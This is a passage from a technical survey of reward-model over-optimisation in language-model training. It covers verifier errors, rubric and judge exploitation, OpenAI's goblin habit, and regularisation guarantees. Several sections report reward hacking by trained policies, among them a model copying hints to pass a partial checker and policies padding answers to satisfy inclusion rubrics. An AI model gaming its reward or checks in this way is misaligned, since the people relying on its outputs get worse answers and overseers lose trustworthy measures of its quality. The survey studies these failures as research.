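which is an average over the reference model's answers of that quality. If the spurious feature is distributed in the same way at every level of quality, m(q) is constant and cancels out. The reward then acts like a weaker version of a correct one. If the distribution varies with quality, the extra factor can favour worse answers.

For a normally distributed s with mean μ(q) and variance v(q), the logarithm of the extra factor is

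log m(q) = (1 − α) · μ(q)/β + (1 − α)² · v(q)/(2β²)

The second term has β² in its denominator, so the variance of the spurious feature matters more as β falls. The policy can therefore come to favor a kind of story with erratic scores over one with accurate scores, even if the reward model overrates neither kind on average. This applies when the reward model makes the same error each time it scores a given story, because the policy can then learn to write the overrated stories more often.

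Gans also gives an example with three answers, whose reference probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Average quality is 0.743 under the reference model and approaches 0.4 as β approaches zero. But because the worst answer's reward is only 0.02 higher than the best one's, average quality falls only once β is small. It is 0.86 at a β of 0.05 and doesn't drop below the reference model's average until β is about 0.008.

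When developers have to build preferences into the policy itself, Gans recommends a larger β as a precaution. In the four-answer example, a β of 1 is safe but raises true quality only from 0.55 to 0.58. The best value is hard to choose because it depends on the size of the largest errors, which the developer doesn't know.

### Accuracy among the highest-scoring answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, asked which errors do the most damage. Their theorem assumes that the quality of the reference model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as it is if quality means percentile rank. A function f turns each answer's quality into its score, and the scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The KL divergence of the target then depends only on β, whatever mistakes f makes, and the target's average quality is

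E[q] = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β · (e^(1/β) − 1))

Here f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of an answer that scores u. The factor e^(u/β) gives most of the weight to high scores. When β is 0.1, the top-scoring tenth of the reference model's answers gets 63% of the weight, and the bottom half gets less than 1%.

The formula makes it possible to compare mistakes in different parts of the range. The table shows average true quality when the reward model ranks every answer correctly, reverses the order of the worst half, or reverses the order of the best half. Without training, the average is 0.5.

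| β | Correct ranking | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Reversing a reward model's ranking of the worst half of responses makes almost no difference under strong optimisation. If the best half is reversed instead, the policy over-optimises, and quality rises at first and then falls back towards its starting point. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also calculate that a reward model that ranks only the best 10% correctly gets close to the optimal result at a moderate KL divergence.

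They conclude that accuracy among high-quality answers is enough, but this assumes that the best 10% of answers receive the top 10% of scores, which means no bad answer can score above them. In the four-answer example, the reward model scores both good stories perfectly and still fails because it scores C higher. A reward model has to be accurate on the answers it scores highest, so it must not overrate bad answers enough to put them there.

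They tried to improve rubrics for such answers. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt, then compared two answers from other models and added or revised criteria to tell them apart. In one version, both answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (a "good" pair), and in another, both came from Gemini 2.5 Pro (a "great" pair). The most elaborate version repeated the process four times, always using the two highest-scoring answers from a pool written by 16 models. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini to check answers against the criteria.

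In the table, accuracy is how often a rubric agreed with GPT-4.1's preference between two answers. The strong answers came from Qwen3-8B and the weak ones from the untrained policy. Ties counted as errors, so an accuracy below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. The last two columns show results for medical policies, and GPT-4.1 judged the win rate against Qwen3-8B.

| Rubric | Accuracy, strong answers | Accuracy, weak answers | Win rate | HealthBench |
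|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

Accuracy on strong answers and the win rate rise together from the first row to the fourth. The rubrics in the last row were slightly less accurate on strong answers than those in the fourth but produced a better policy, so accuracy on this set of strong answers can't be the only thing that affects how good the policy is.

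In longer runs on medical and financial prompts, policies trained with the initial rubrics or with rubrics refined on a single pair peaked early, then declined quickly. Policies trained with the most refined rubrics declined much later, so better rubrics delayed over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it.

Training a Bradley-Terry model on excellent answers didn't work as well. The medical win rate was 22.4% when the reward model was trained on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 26.8% when it was trained on the policy's own answers. Using both kinds raised the win rate to 30.7% but didn't improve the HealthBench score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suspect that the Gemini answers led the reward model to give high scores to superficial features that a language-model judge also scores highly.

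It's unclear how well these results apply to stories, because the researchers excluded creative writing from their own set of general prompts and kept only prompts for which one answer could be objectively better. Their example of a prompt with many good answers was a request for a good bedtime story.

### How training can enlarge an error

Training can also magnify errors in ways that the target distribution doesn't capture. Suppose a GRPO group contains fifteen good stories that score 1.0 and one copy of C that scores 1.1. C leads by only 0.1 points, but its advantage is 3.87 because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

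An error can spread even when it earns no more reward than a correct answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies a program that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, which the paper calls hacks. Accepted answers get a reward of 1 and all others get 0.

Let p be the probability that the program accepts an answer, and h the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the changes of weights that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. If training follows the exact gradient, the odds of a hack against a correct answer change at the rate

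d/dt log(p_H / p_G) = p(1 − p) · [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + h · ‖s_H − s_G‖² ]

where p_H and p_G are the probabilities of a hack and a correct answer. The second term in the brackets is never negative. For given values of s_H and s_G, it grows with the share of hacks, because a policy that produces more hacks receives more of its reward for them. The first term is positive if learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. It can also be negative, and if it's negative enough, the share of hacks shrinks.

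In simulations with a simple policy, the change in correctness depended on what share of accepted answers were hacks at the start. When the share was 10%, correctness rose throughout the run. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code. The program checked only the last two of the answer's twelve digits. Every prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could hack the check by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds without a KL penalty, using only 320 sampled answers in each run.

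| Test result | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Answers correct | 30.5% | 2.2% |
| Hacks among accepted answers | 56.2% | 97.8% |

These are averages over five runs, all of which changed in the same direction. A second starting mixture gave a similar result, with correctness falling from 31.2% to 0.5%.

The target distribution can't explain this outcome. Hacks and correct answers earn the same reward, so with a KL penalty the target would keep them in their original proportions. A policy that reached that target and had almost all its answers accepted would be correct roughly 44% of the time, an improvement on 30.5%. Copying a hint is probably easier for a small model than replacing six digits, so attempts to copy may have earned the reward more reliably than attempts to solve the problem. The experiment shows how quickly training can amplify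 a hack that a model can already use, but not how often a model would discover one or whether a KL penalty would have helped.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone isn't enough to determine whether accepted answers are wrong, because the program's verdicts would be the same whether all the accepted answers were correct or many were hacks. For the same reason, no correction based only on the policy and the program's rewards can guarantee fewer hacks without reducing correct answers. This applies to any diversity-preserving objective that uses no other information, although one might still help in particular cases.

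Checking correctness separately provides the missing information. In another set of runs, the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted answers, about 72 per run, and adjusted the updates to make the hacks they found less likely. Correctness rose to 95.2%.

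## Training runs that exploited the reward

Several recent studies of over-optimisation still follow the design that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022, in which a gold evaluator labels the training data for a proxy and later scores the policy trained against it. Their experiments also produced a curve. They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the two. With the starting policy's gold score set to 0, the gold score during reinforcement learning followed

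R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend mainly on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. Since the KL divergence is the square of d, a policy with about 7.4 times the divergence of the best policy is no better than the untrained model.

They fitted a slightly different curve, R(d) = d · (a − b · d), to best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and returns the one of n answers that the proxy scores highest. They chose this formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it also predicted later results with n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so a divergence that is safe with one method may not be safe with the other.

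Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked at a higher KL divergence. Proxies of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but it didn't over-optimise sooner, as its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues think b mostly reflects text outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

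*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain in gold score is proportional to that quantity, going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the gain by about 41%. The researchers selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy, so they haven't shown that the rule holds for reinforcement learning.

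A gold model can only expose errors that the proxy doesn't share with it. If both overrate long answers, both scores rise together and the experiment looks like a success. The gold score can also rise while the policy loses variety, so detecting that loss requires comparing many answers. A habit that one reward encouraged can also spread to answers where that reward never applied, and the gold score won't reveal it. Detecting the spread requires counting how often the habit appears in other settings.

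### Judges of fiction

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) applied the proxy-and-gold design to creative writing. The gold evaluator was Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs from *LitBench*, the dataset of Reddit stories paired by votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labelled about 21,800 other pairs, and the researchers trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its choices. Some judges gave only their choice and learned by imitating the labels. Others reasoned before choosing and learned through GRPO, with a reward for matching the label.

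Each judge then trained policies by online direct preference optimisation (online DPO), which works as follows:

1. The current policy writes two stories for each prompt in a batch of 192.
2. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and the program discards pairs where the two verdicts cancel out.
3. For the chosen story y_c and the rejected story y_r, the program adjusts the policy to reduce the loss

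   −log σ( β · [ log(π(y_c) / π₀(y_c)) − log(π(y_r) / π₀(y_r)) ] )

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with each story's score replaced by β times the change in its log-probability. β plays the same role as in the KL penalty. For a gap of one point at a β of 0.1, the policy has to raise the chosen story's probability relative to the rejected one's by a factor of e¹⁰. At 0.02, the value in most of the runs, the factor is e⁵⁰. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) had already found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods of this type, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold score.

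Every ten steps, the researchers saved stories from the policy, and the gold evaluator compared them with stories from other snapshots. The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison.

On fixed pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than answer-only judges did at every size, but the policies trained with them were usually worse. The table shows the best gold rating with an answer-only judge minus the best with a reasoning judge of the same size.

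| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the answer-only judge's policy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 (−134 to 49) |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 (43 to 176) |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 (−32 to 104) |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 (104 to 239) |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 (49 to 241) |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 (−67 to 143) |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 (128 to 488) |
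| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 (158 to 573) |

The answer-only judge did better in seven of the eight settings. Its average lead was 126 points, so the gold evaluator would choose the story from the policy trained with it about two times in three. The intervals come from resampling the recorded comparisons and don't include variation between training runs, since each entry compares a single pair of runs. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the result doesn't show that reasoning itself caused the difference.

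Extra training could make a judge more accurate but worse at training a policy. One reasoning judge matched the gold evaluator on 79.2% of pairs after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained a better policy. Larger judges produced better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. In a fit across the answer-only runs, each doubling of the judge's size was associated with a gain of about 136 points.

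The clearest over-optimisation came in a run where a reasoning judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501, while its rating from the training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The two scales are separate, so ratings can only be compared within each one. At these ratings, the gold evaluator would choose the earlier policy's story 85% of the time, and the judge would choose the later policy's story 72% of the time.

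The size of that fall is uncertain because the same policy had a gold rating of 577 at step 450 and dropped 76 points in the last ten steps. Measuring from the best snapshot also exaggerates any decline. Across the eight settings in the table, policies lost an average of 130 points between their best and last snapshots with reasoning judges, and 60 with answer-only judges.

Raychev and colleagues tried five values of β with an answer-only judge and found that smaller values, which let the policy move further from the reference model, generally gave better gold ratings. The best gold rating was about 378 at a β of 0.1 and at least 1,122 at 0.002, although 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. This counts against assuming that staying close to the reference is enough to protect a policy from its judge's errors. The rising part of Gao and colleagues' curve would predict the same pattern, and lowering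 β also helped at first in the four-answer example. The runs lasted only 260 steps, so they don't show how the policy with the smallest β would have fared later.

The strongest sign of lost variety came when an answer-only judge with 4 billion parameters trained a policy of the same size. In the snapshot with the highest gold rating, 94% of the stories had the same opening line. The gold evaluator could not penalise this because it only compares two stories for the same prompt. Raychev and colleagues made only this surface check of variety, and they give no figure for the policy before training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists habits from other creative-writing runs: stories of well over 2,000 words, sentimental epilogues, and invented societies that stand for a single emotional lesson.

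All the gold ratings depend on a language model that learned from human-written stories. The reward model in *LitBench* was much less accurate on machine-written stories, and this gold evaluator may have the same weakness. It also belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the judges. Like the answer-only judges, it chooses without reasoning, which may favour the policies trained with them. The researchers also had a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters compare the best answer-only and reasoning policies, and it preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons. This check covered only the best snapshots, so it can't confirm that the fall from 803 to 501 was a real loss of quality. No human readers judged the stories, and the researchers didn't test whether any habits the policies learned spread beyond fiction.

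### Rubrics that mostly reward inclusion

A rubric reward can fail because the model checking the criteria makes mistakes, or because the criteria leave out something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini to check the criteria and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate checker. Three evaluators (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the trained policies' answers against the same criteria.

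Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the checker had newly begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three evaluators rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Some of the rejections with GPT-OSS-120B may be the evaluators' mistakes, because on a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, the evaluators agreed with the experts only about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did.

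Training multiplied the checkers' existing mistakes more than it uncovered new kinds. A language model sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the checker gave credit for something the answer had implied or left out.
- In 29.4%, the checker accepted something that was merely related to the requirement.

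These proportions barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both checkers, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many such mistakes.

On HealthBench, the benchmark with physician-written criteria, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the checker rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Training with the weaker checker erased about a fifth of the policy's gain, but the policy still finished well above its starting score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another medical run. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined as the proxy score climbed to 72%.

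Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside evaluator. They showed the policy the rubric along with the prompt, sampled ten answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became when the policy saw only the prompt. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In every run, it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the evaluators' score, while the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising until almost the end.

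Better checking didn't make up for gaps in the rubrics. The researchers had a language model classify nearly 13,000 medical criteria. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about what to avoid, such as false statements, carried only 8.6%, so the policy could lose very little reward by ignoring them. During the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, satisfaction of the inclusion criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of the avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the rise added about 13.4 points out of 100 to the reward, and the fall subtracted less than 0.2.

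The three evaluators preferred this policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts when they didn't. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
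| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to make more claims, but the proportion of false claims was no higher. Much of the loss in factual correctness may therefore have come from the answers making more claims.

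The evaluators' instructions may have exaggerated their preference for the original model. Evaluators were told to count false claims and to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it penalises what the rubrics encouraged. HealthBench, by contrast, shares some of the training reward's bias as a gold evaluator, because inclusion criteria make up 76.1% of its weight. This may be why it rated the trained policy above the original model.

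When the evaluators compared answers to HealthBench's prompts without seeing any criteria, the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues consider the weaker effects on HealthBench consistent with its more balanced criteria, but that balance can't explain the smaller fall in these ratings, because the policy had trained on the unbalanced rubrics and the evaluators didn't see HealthBench's criteria.

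The study measured quality in several ways but didn't measure variety. Answers also grew longer on HealthBench's prompts, which weren't part of the training. But those prompts are also medical questions, so the result doesn't show whether answers would grow longer on other tasks.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its released models' habit of using the words "goblin" and "gremlin" to a reward for style. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor, and one reward in training encouraged answers that fitted it. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without those words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with them higher. This figure doesn't measure how large the advantage was, but its recurrence across so many datasets suggests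 a bias rather than random noise.

After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI found the link to the Nerdy personality after GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase. Responses with that personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, they mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

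The habit also appeared outside that personality. As mentions increased during training in samples with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality, used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

The target distribution can't explain this spread, because each prompt has its own target, and a reward that applies only under the Nerdy prompt leaves the other targets unchanged. But the policy uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that makes goblins more likely under one prompt can also make them more likely under others. OpenAI describes a further route, in which developers use a model's answers as fine-tuning data and the next model learns the habit from them. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same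 habit, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

It is less clear how far the habit had reached ordinary users before GPT-5.5. *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's findings, reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, use of "goblin" rose by 3,881.4% under the Nerdy personality but fell by 3.2% under the default one. If those figures are right, the spread OpenAI saw in its training samples hardly showed in default ChatGPT over those versions, and the increase in GPT-5.5 is stronger evidence that the spread reached a released model.

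OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. According to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026), the instruction barred the model from mentioning such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

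OpenAI measured how common the habit was and where it appeared, but it reports no score for the quality of the answers. It says a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, so a judge that reads one answer at a time would have had little reason to penalize it. Users and employees noticed the pattern without a drop in an evaluation to alert them. OpenAI also doesn't report how varied the metaphors were. Word counts alone can't show this, because the goblins may have replaced a wider range of images or some other stock phrase.

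## Why a more varied policy might be harmed less

A policy that keeps several kinds of high-scoring answer depends less on any one score being right. Researchers first made this argument in molecule design, where laboratory tests later show which candidates work. Theorems show that regularised reinforcement learning offers a second kind of protection, but it comes mainly from staying close to the reference model rather than from variety.

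### Hedging in molecule design

A computer can score millions of candidate drugs, but only experiments show which ones work. In *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) introduced generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, to choose which candidates to test. They argue that variety matters most when the score is uncertain, such as when a simulation of how a molecule binds to a protein is used in place of a test on cells.

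A GFlowNet learns to produce each object y with a probability proportional to its reward R(y), which must be positive:

π(y) = R(y) / Σ R(y′)

It builds the object in steps and treats reward as a quantity that flows from the empty object, through partial ones, to the finished ones. For text written from left to right, the flow through an opening is the total reward of the stories that begin that way. The four lighthouse stories have rewards of 9, 3, 3 and 1. If only the first two open with a storm, they carry 12 of the 16 units of reward, so the policy opens with a storm 75% of the time. In three quarters of those cases it continues with the story that has a reward of 9, which gives that story a probability of 56%.

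*Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets* (Jain, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller version of the argument, describing antibiotic development as a series of filters. Approximate models score about a million candidates, tests on cells cover about a thousand, trials in small mammals about ten, and human trials about one. When a candidate fails a later test, similar candidates are likely to fail too, while candidates from other modes probably have different properties. The aim is for at least one candidate to work. If four modes each have an independent 30% chance of working, a batch from one mode succeeds 30% of the time and a batch covering all four succeeds 76% of the time.

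A chatbot user usually gets one answer, without a laboratory to test a batch and pick the best. If the four modes were kinds of story, a policy that wrote each kind equally often would still give a good story only 30% of the time on average. Variety would make extreme outcomes less likely, since a policy that wrote only one kind would give good stories to either every user or none. But spreading probability raises expected quality only if the modes that gain probability are better, on average, than those that lose it.

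Even the reduction in risk depends on the errors being different. If the errors of k modes each have variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ, the average error of an even mixture has variance

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If a policy spreads its outputs evenly over ten modes whose reward errors are independent and have equal variance, the variance of its average error is 90% lower than with a single mode. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance is only 45% lower, and no number of modes could reduce it by more than half.

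Jain and colleagues also retrain their scoring model on the experimental results after each round, which can correct its mistakes before the next one. A policy trained against a fixed reward model has no such feedback. *Local Search GFlowNets* (2023) repeats the claim that diverse, high-reward samples are crucial for robustness to a misspecified proxy. But it doesn't test that claim, because it measures only how closely the samples match the target reward distribution and how many modes they cover. *Improved Off-policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design* (2024) warns that the scoring model is often highly unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. It adds a conservative search to GFlowNet training, which suggests that variety alone wasn't enough protection.

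### Proportional to which reward?

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) applied GFlowNets to language models in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*. In their ethics statement, they briefly suggest that diverse sampling can help prevent reward hacking when developers fine-tune models on human feedback or another external reward, but none of their main experiments used a reward model trained on human preferences.

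Whether sampling in proportion to reward gives any protection depends on how the reward is defined. If R(y) is π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where r is the reward model's score, the GFlowNet's target is the usual target distribution G. In the four-answer example, with a β of 0.01, this target puts 99.6% of the probability on the overrated answer C. Bengio and colleagues note that raising the reward to a power controls how selective the policy is.

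Using the raw score as R would spread probability more widely. In the same example, A and B would each get about 28%, C about 31% and D about 14%, and average true quality would be 0.69. That average is far better than the 0.20 at a β of 0.01, but C would still be about 300 times as likely as in the reference model.

With the raw score, the result also depends on how many bad answers exist. If C had a hundred different wordings, each scoring 1.1, together they would take 98% of the probability, and average quality would fall to 0.22. Nonsense is a greater danger because meaningless texts vastly outnumber good stories, so even a tiny positive reward for each could add up to most of the total.

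Hu and colleagues avoid this by using a language model's probabilities in the reward. When they train a model to write reasoning between a question and its known answer, the reward is the probability of the whole sequence. This is proportional to the reference model's probability of the reasoning times its probability of the answer given that reasoning. The target is therefore the usual one with a β of 1 and the log-probability of the answer as the score. This target keeps the policy close to the reference model, so any protection could come from closeness as well as from variety.

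### A guarantee from staying close

Closeness to the reference model does give a mathematical guarantee. As before, let e(y) be the amount by which the reward model overrates an answer, so that its true quality is q(y) = r(y) − e(y). Write E₀ for an average over the reference model's answers and E_π for an average over the policy's. To see how much overrating the policy can collect, consider a distribution that favours overrated answers as strongly as possible at a given β:

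W(y) = π₀(y) · exp(e(y)/β) / M, where M = E₀[ exp(e/β) ]

The KL divergence of the policy from W can't be negative. Writing it out gives

KL(π ‖ W) = KL(π ‖ π₀) − E_π[e]/β + log M ≥ 0

Rearranging this limits the average overrating:

E_π[e] ≤ β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + β · log M

Subtracting both sides from the average score then gives a lower bound on true quality:

E_π[q] ≥ E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − β · log E₀[ exp(e/β) ]

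The first two terms on the right are the usual training objective, which a developer can estimate during training. The last term is a penalty for the reward model's errors. The table shows the bound for the target distribution in the four-answer example, where the reference model's true quality is 0.55.

| β | Guaranteed true quality | Actual true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
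| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At a β of 0.1, the objective is 0.78 and the deduction for errors is 0.22. At 0.01, the deduction is 0.83, and the guarantee is no better than the quality of C. The bound also holds if any other positive number replaces β, but the best choice raises the guarantee for the policy trained at 0.1 to only about 0.63. A developer couldn't calculate any of these guarantees without knowing how badly the reward model overrates C and how rare C is.

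Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, state the result as a game against an imaginary adversary who changes the rewards. If M is at most 1, the charge for errors disappears and true quality is at least as high as the training objective. But a reward model that overrates some answers can meet this condition only if it underrates others. For a given policy, the worst errors that the condition allows are

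e(y) = β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

At a β of 0.1, the target policy in the example is therefore protected if the reward model overrates A and B by 0.22 and C by 0.32 while underrating D by 0.28. With those errors corrected, every answer is worth 0.78, so it doesn't matter which one the policy chooses. The reward model's actual error is outside the set of errors the policy is protected against, because it overrates C by 0.9 and doesn't underrate any answer, which makes M about 9.1.

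Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, had proved a related result for a wide class of penalties. The policy that maximises a penalised objective is also optimal for some worst-case reward. In their theorem, the adversary is also penalised for changing the rewards, and when the policy has an entropy penalty, the adversary's penalty grows exponentially with the size of the change. When the policy has a KL penalty, the adversary's penalty is β · (M − 1). In the example, with a β of 0.1, this is 0.0002 for lowering C's reward by 0.1 and 0.81 for lowering it by 0.9.

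Being optimal for a worst-case reward is a weak property on its own, because every policy is optimal when every answer has a reward of 0.78 after the adversary's changes. The lower bound is more informative, since it limits how much quality the policy can lose.

### The weaker guarantee for entropy

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) studies policies trained to maximise reward plus an entropy bonus, with no reference model. In one example, a robot learns to push a puck to a goal. With ordinary training, it settles on one route, and when the researchers add an obstacle, it almost always hits it. With the entropy bonus, the robot learns many routes, some of which still work. Hedging helps here because the obstacle blocks only some of the routes.

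They also prove that the entropy-regularised objective equals the policy's reward under the worst case in a certain set of altered reward functions. For a single choice among a finite number of answers, with η as the coefficient of the entropy bonus, Brekelmans and colleagues give the condition for a reward to be in such a set as

Σ exp( e(y)/η ) ≤ 1

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Every term is positive, so none can exceed 1, which means that e(y) can't be positive for any answer. The guarantee therefore covers only reward models that underrate every answer. Over-optimisation involves the opposite error.

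Brekelmans and colleagues resolve this by replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards a uniform distribution. The optimal policy is the same, and the guarantee now allows some overrating, but the guarantee is of little use for text. If answers are 1,000 tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the logarithm of the number of possible answers is about 11,500. A policy with an entropy of 1,000 would then have a KL divergence of about 10,500 from the uniform distribution. With η at 0.1, the guarantee would be about 1,050 points below the average score, even if the reward model made no errors. A language model is a far better reference because it assigns almost no probability to nonsense.

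Eysenbach and Levine note that robustness requires relatively large entropy coefficients. In language training, a large coefficient would push the policy towards random text unless a KL penalty kept it near the reference model.

Hu and colleagues nevertheless cite this work to explain one of their results. They trained a 6-billion-parameter model to solve addition and subtraction problems step by step with a calculator. On problems with three numbers, GFlowNet training reached 95.2% accuracy and proximal policy optimization (PPO) reached 30.6%. On problems with five numbers, longer than any in training, they reached 40.7% and 5.6%. PPO produced sequences that earned high rewards but didn't use the calculator correctly. Hu and colleagues conclude that the GFlowNet is robust to the misspecified reward because it matches the whole distribution and doesn't collapse to one mode.

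The gap is large, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. GFlowNet training can use stored examples as well as the policy's own samples, and Hu and colleagues seeded the stored set with 50 worked solutions. The training target also included the reference model's probabilities. A fairer test of hedging would compare a varied policy with a concentrated one at the same distance from the reference model.

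### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how much more often a policy can give any answer than the reference model does. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). For a language model, the base distribution can be the reference model's answers, ranked by the reward model's score. A program could approximate a 0.1-quantilizer by sampling 1,000 answers from the reference model and choosing one at random from the 100 with the highest scores.

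No answer can become more than 1/q times as likely as before, because at most all of its original probability falls in the selected fraction, and the quantilizer divides that by q. For any cost c(y) that is never negative, this gives

E_π[c] ≤ E₀[c] / q

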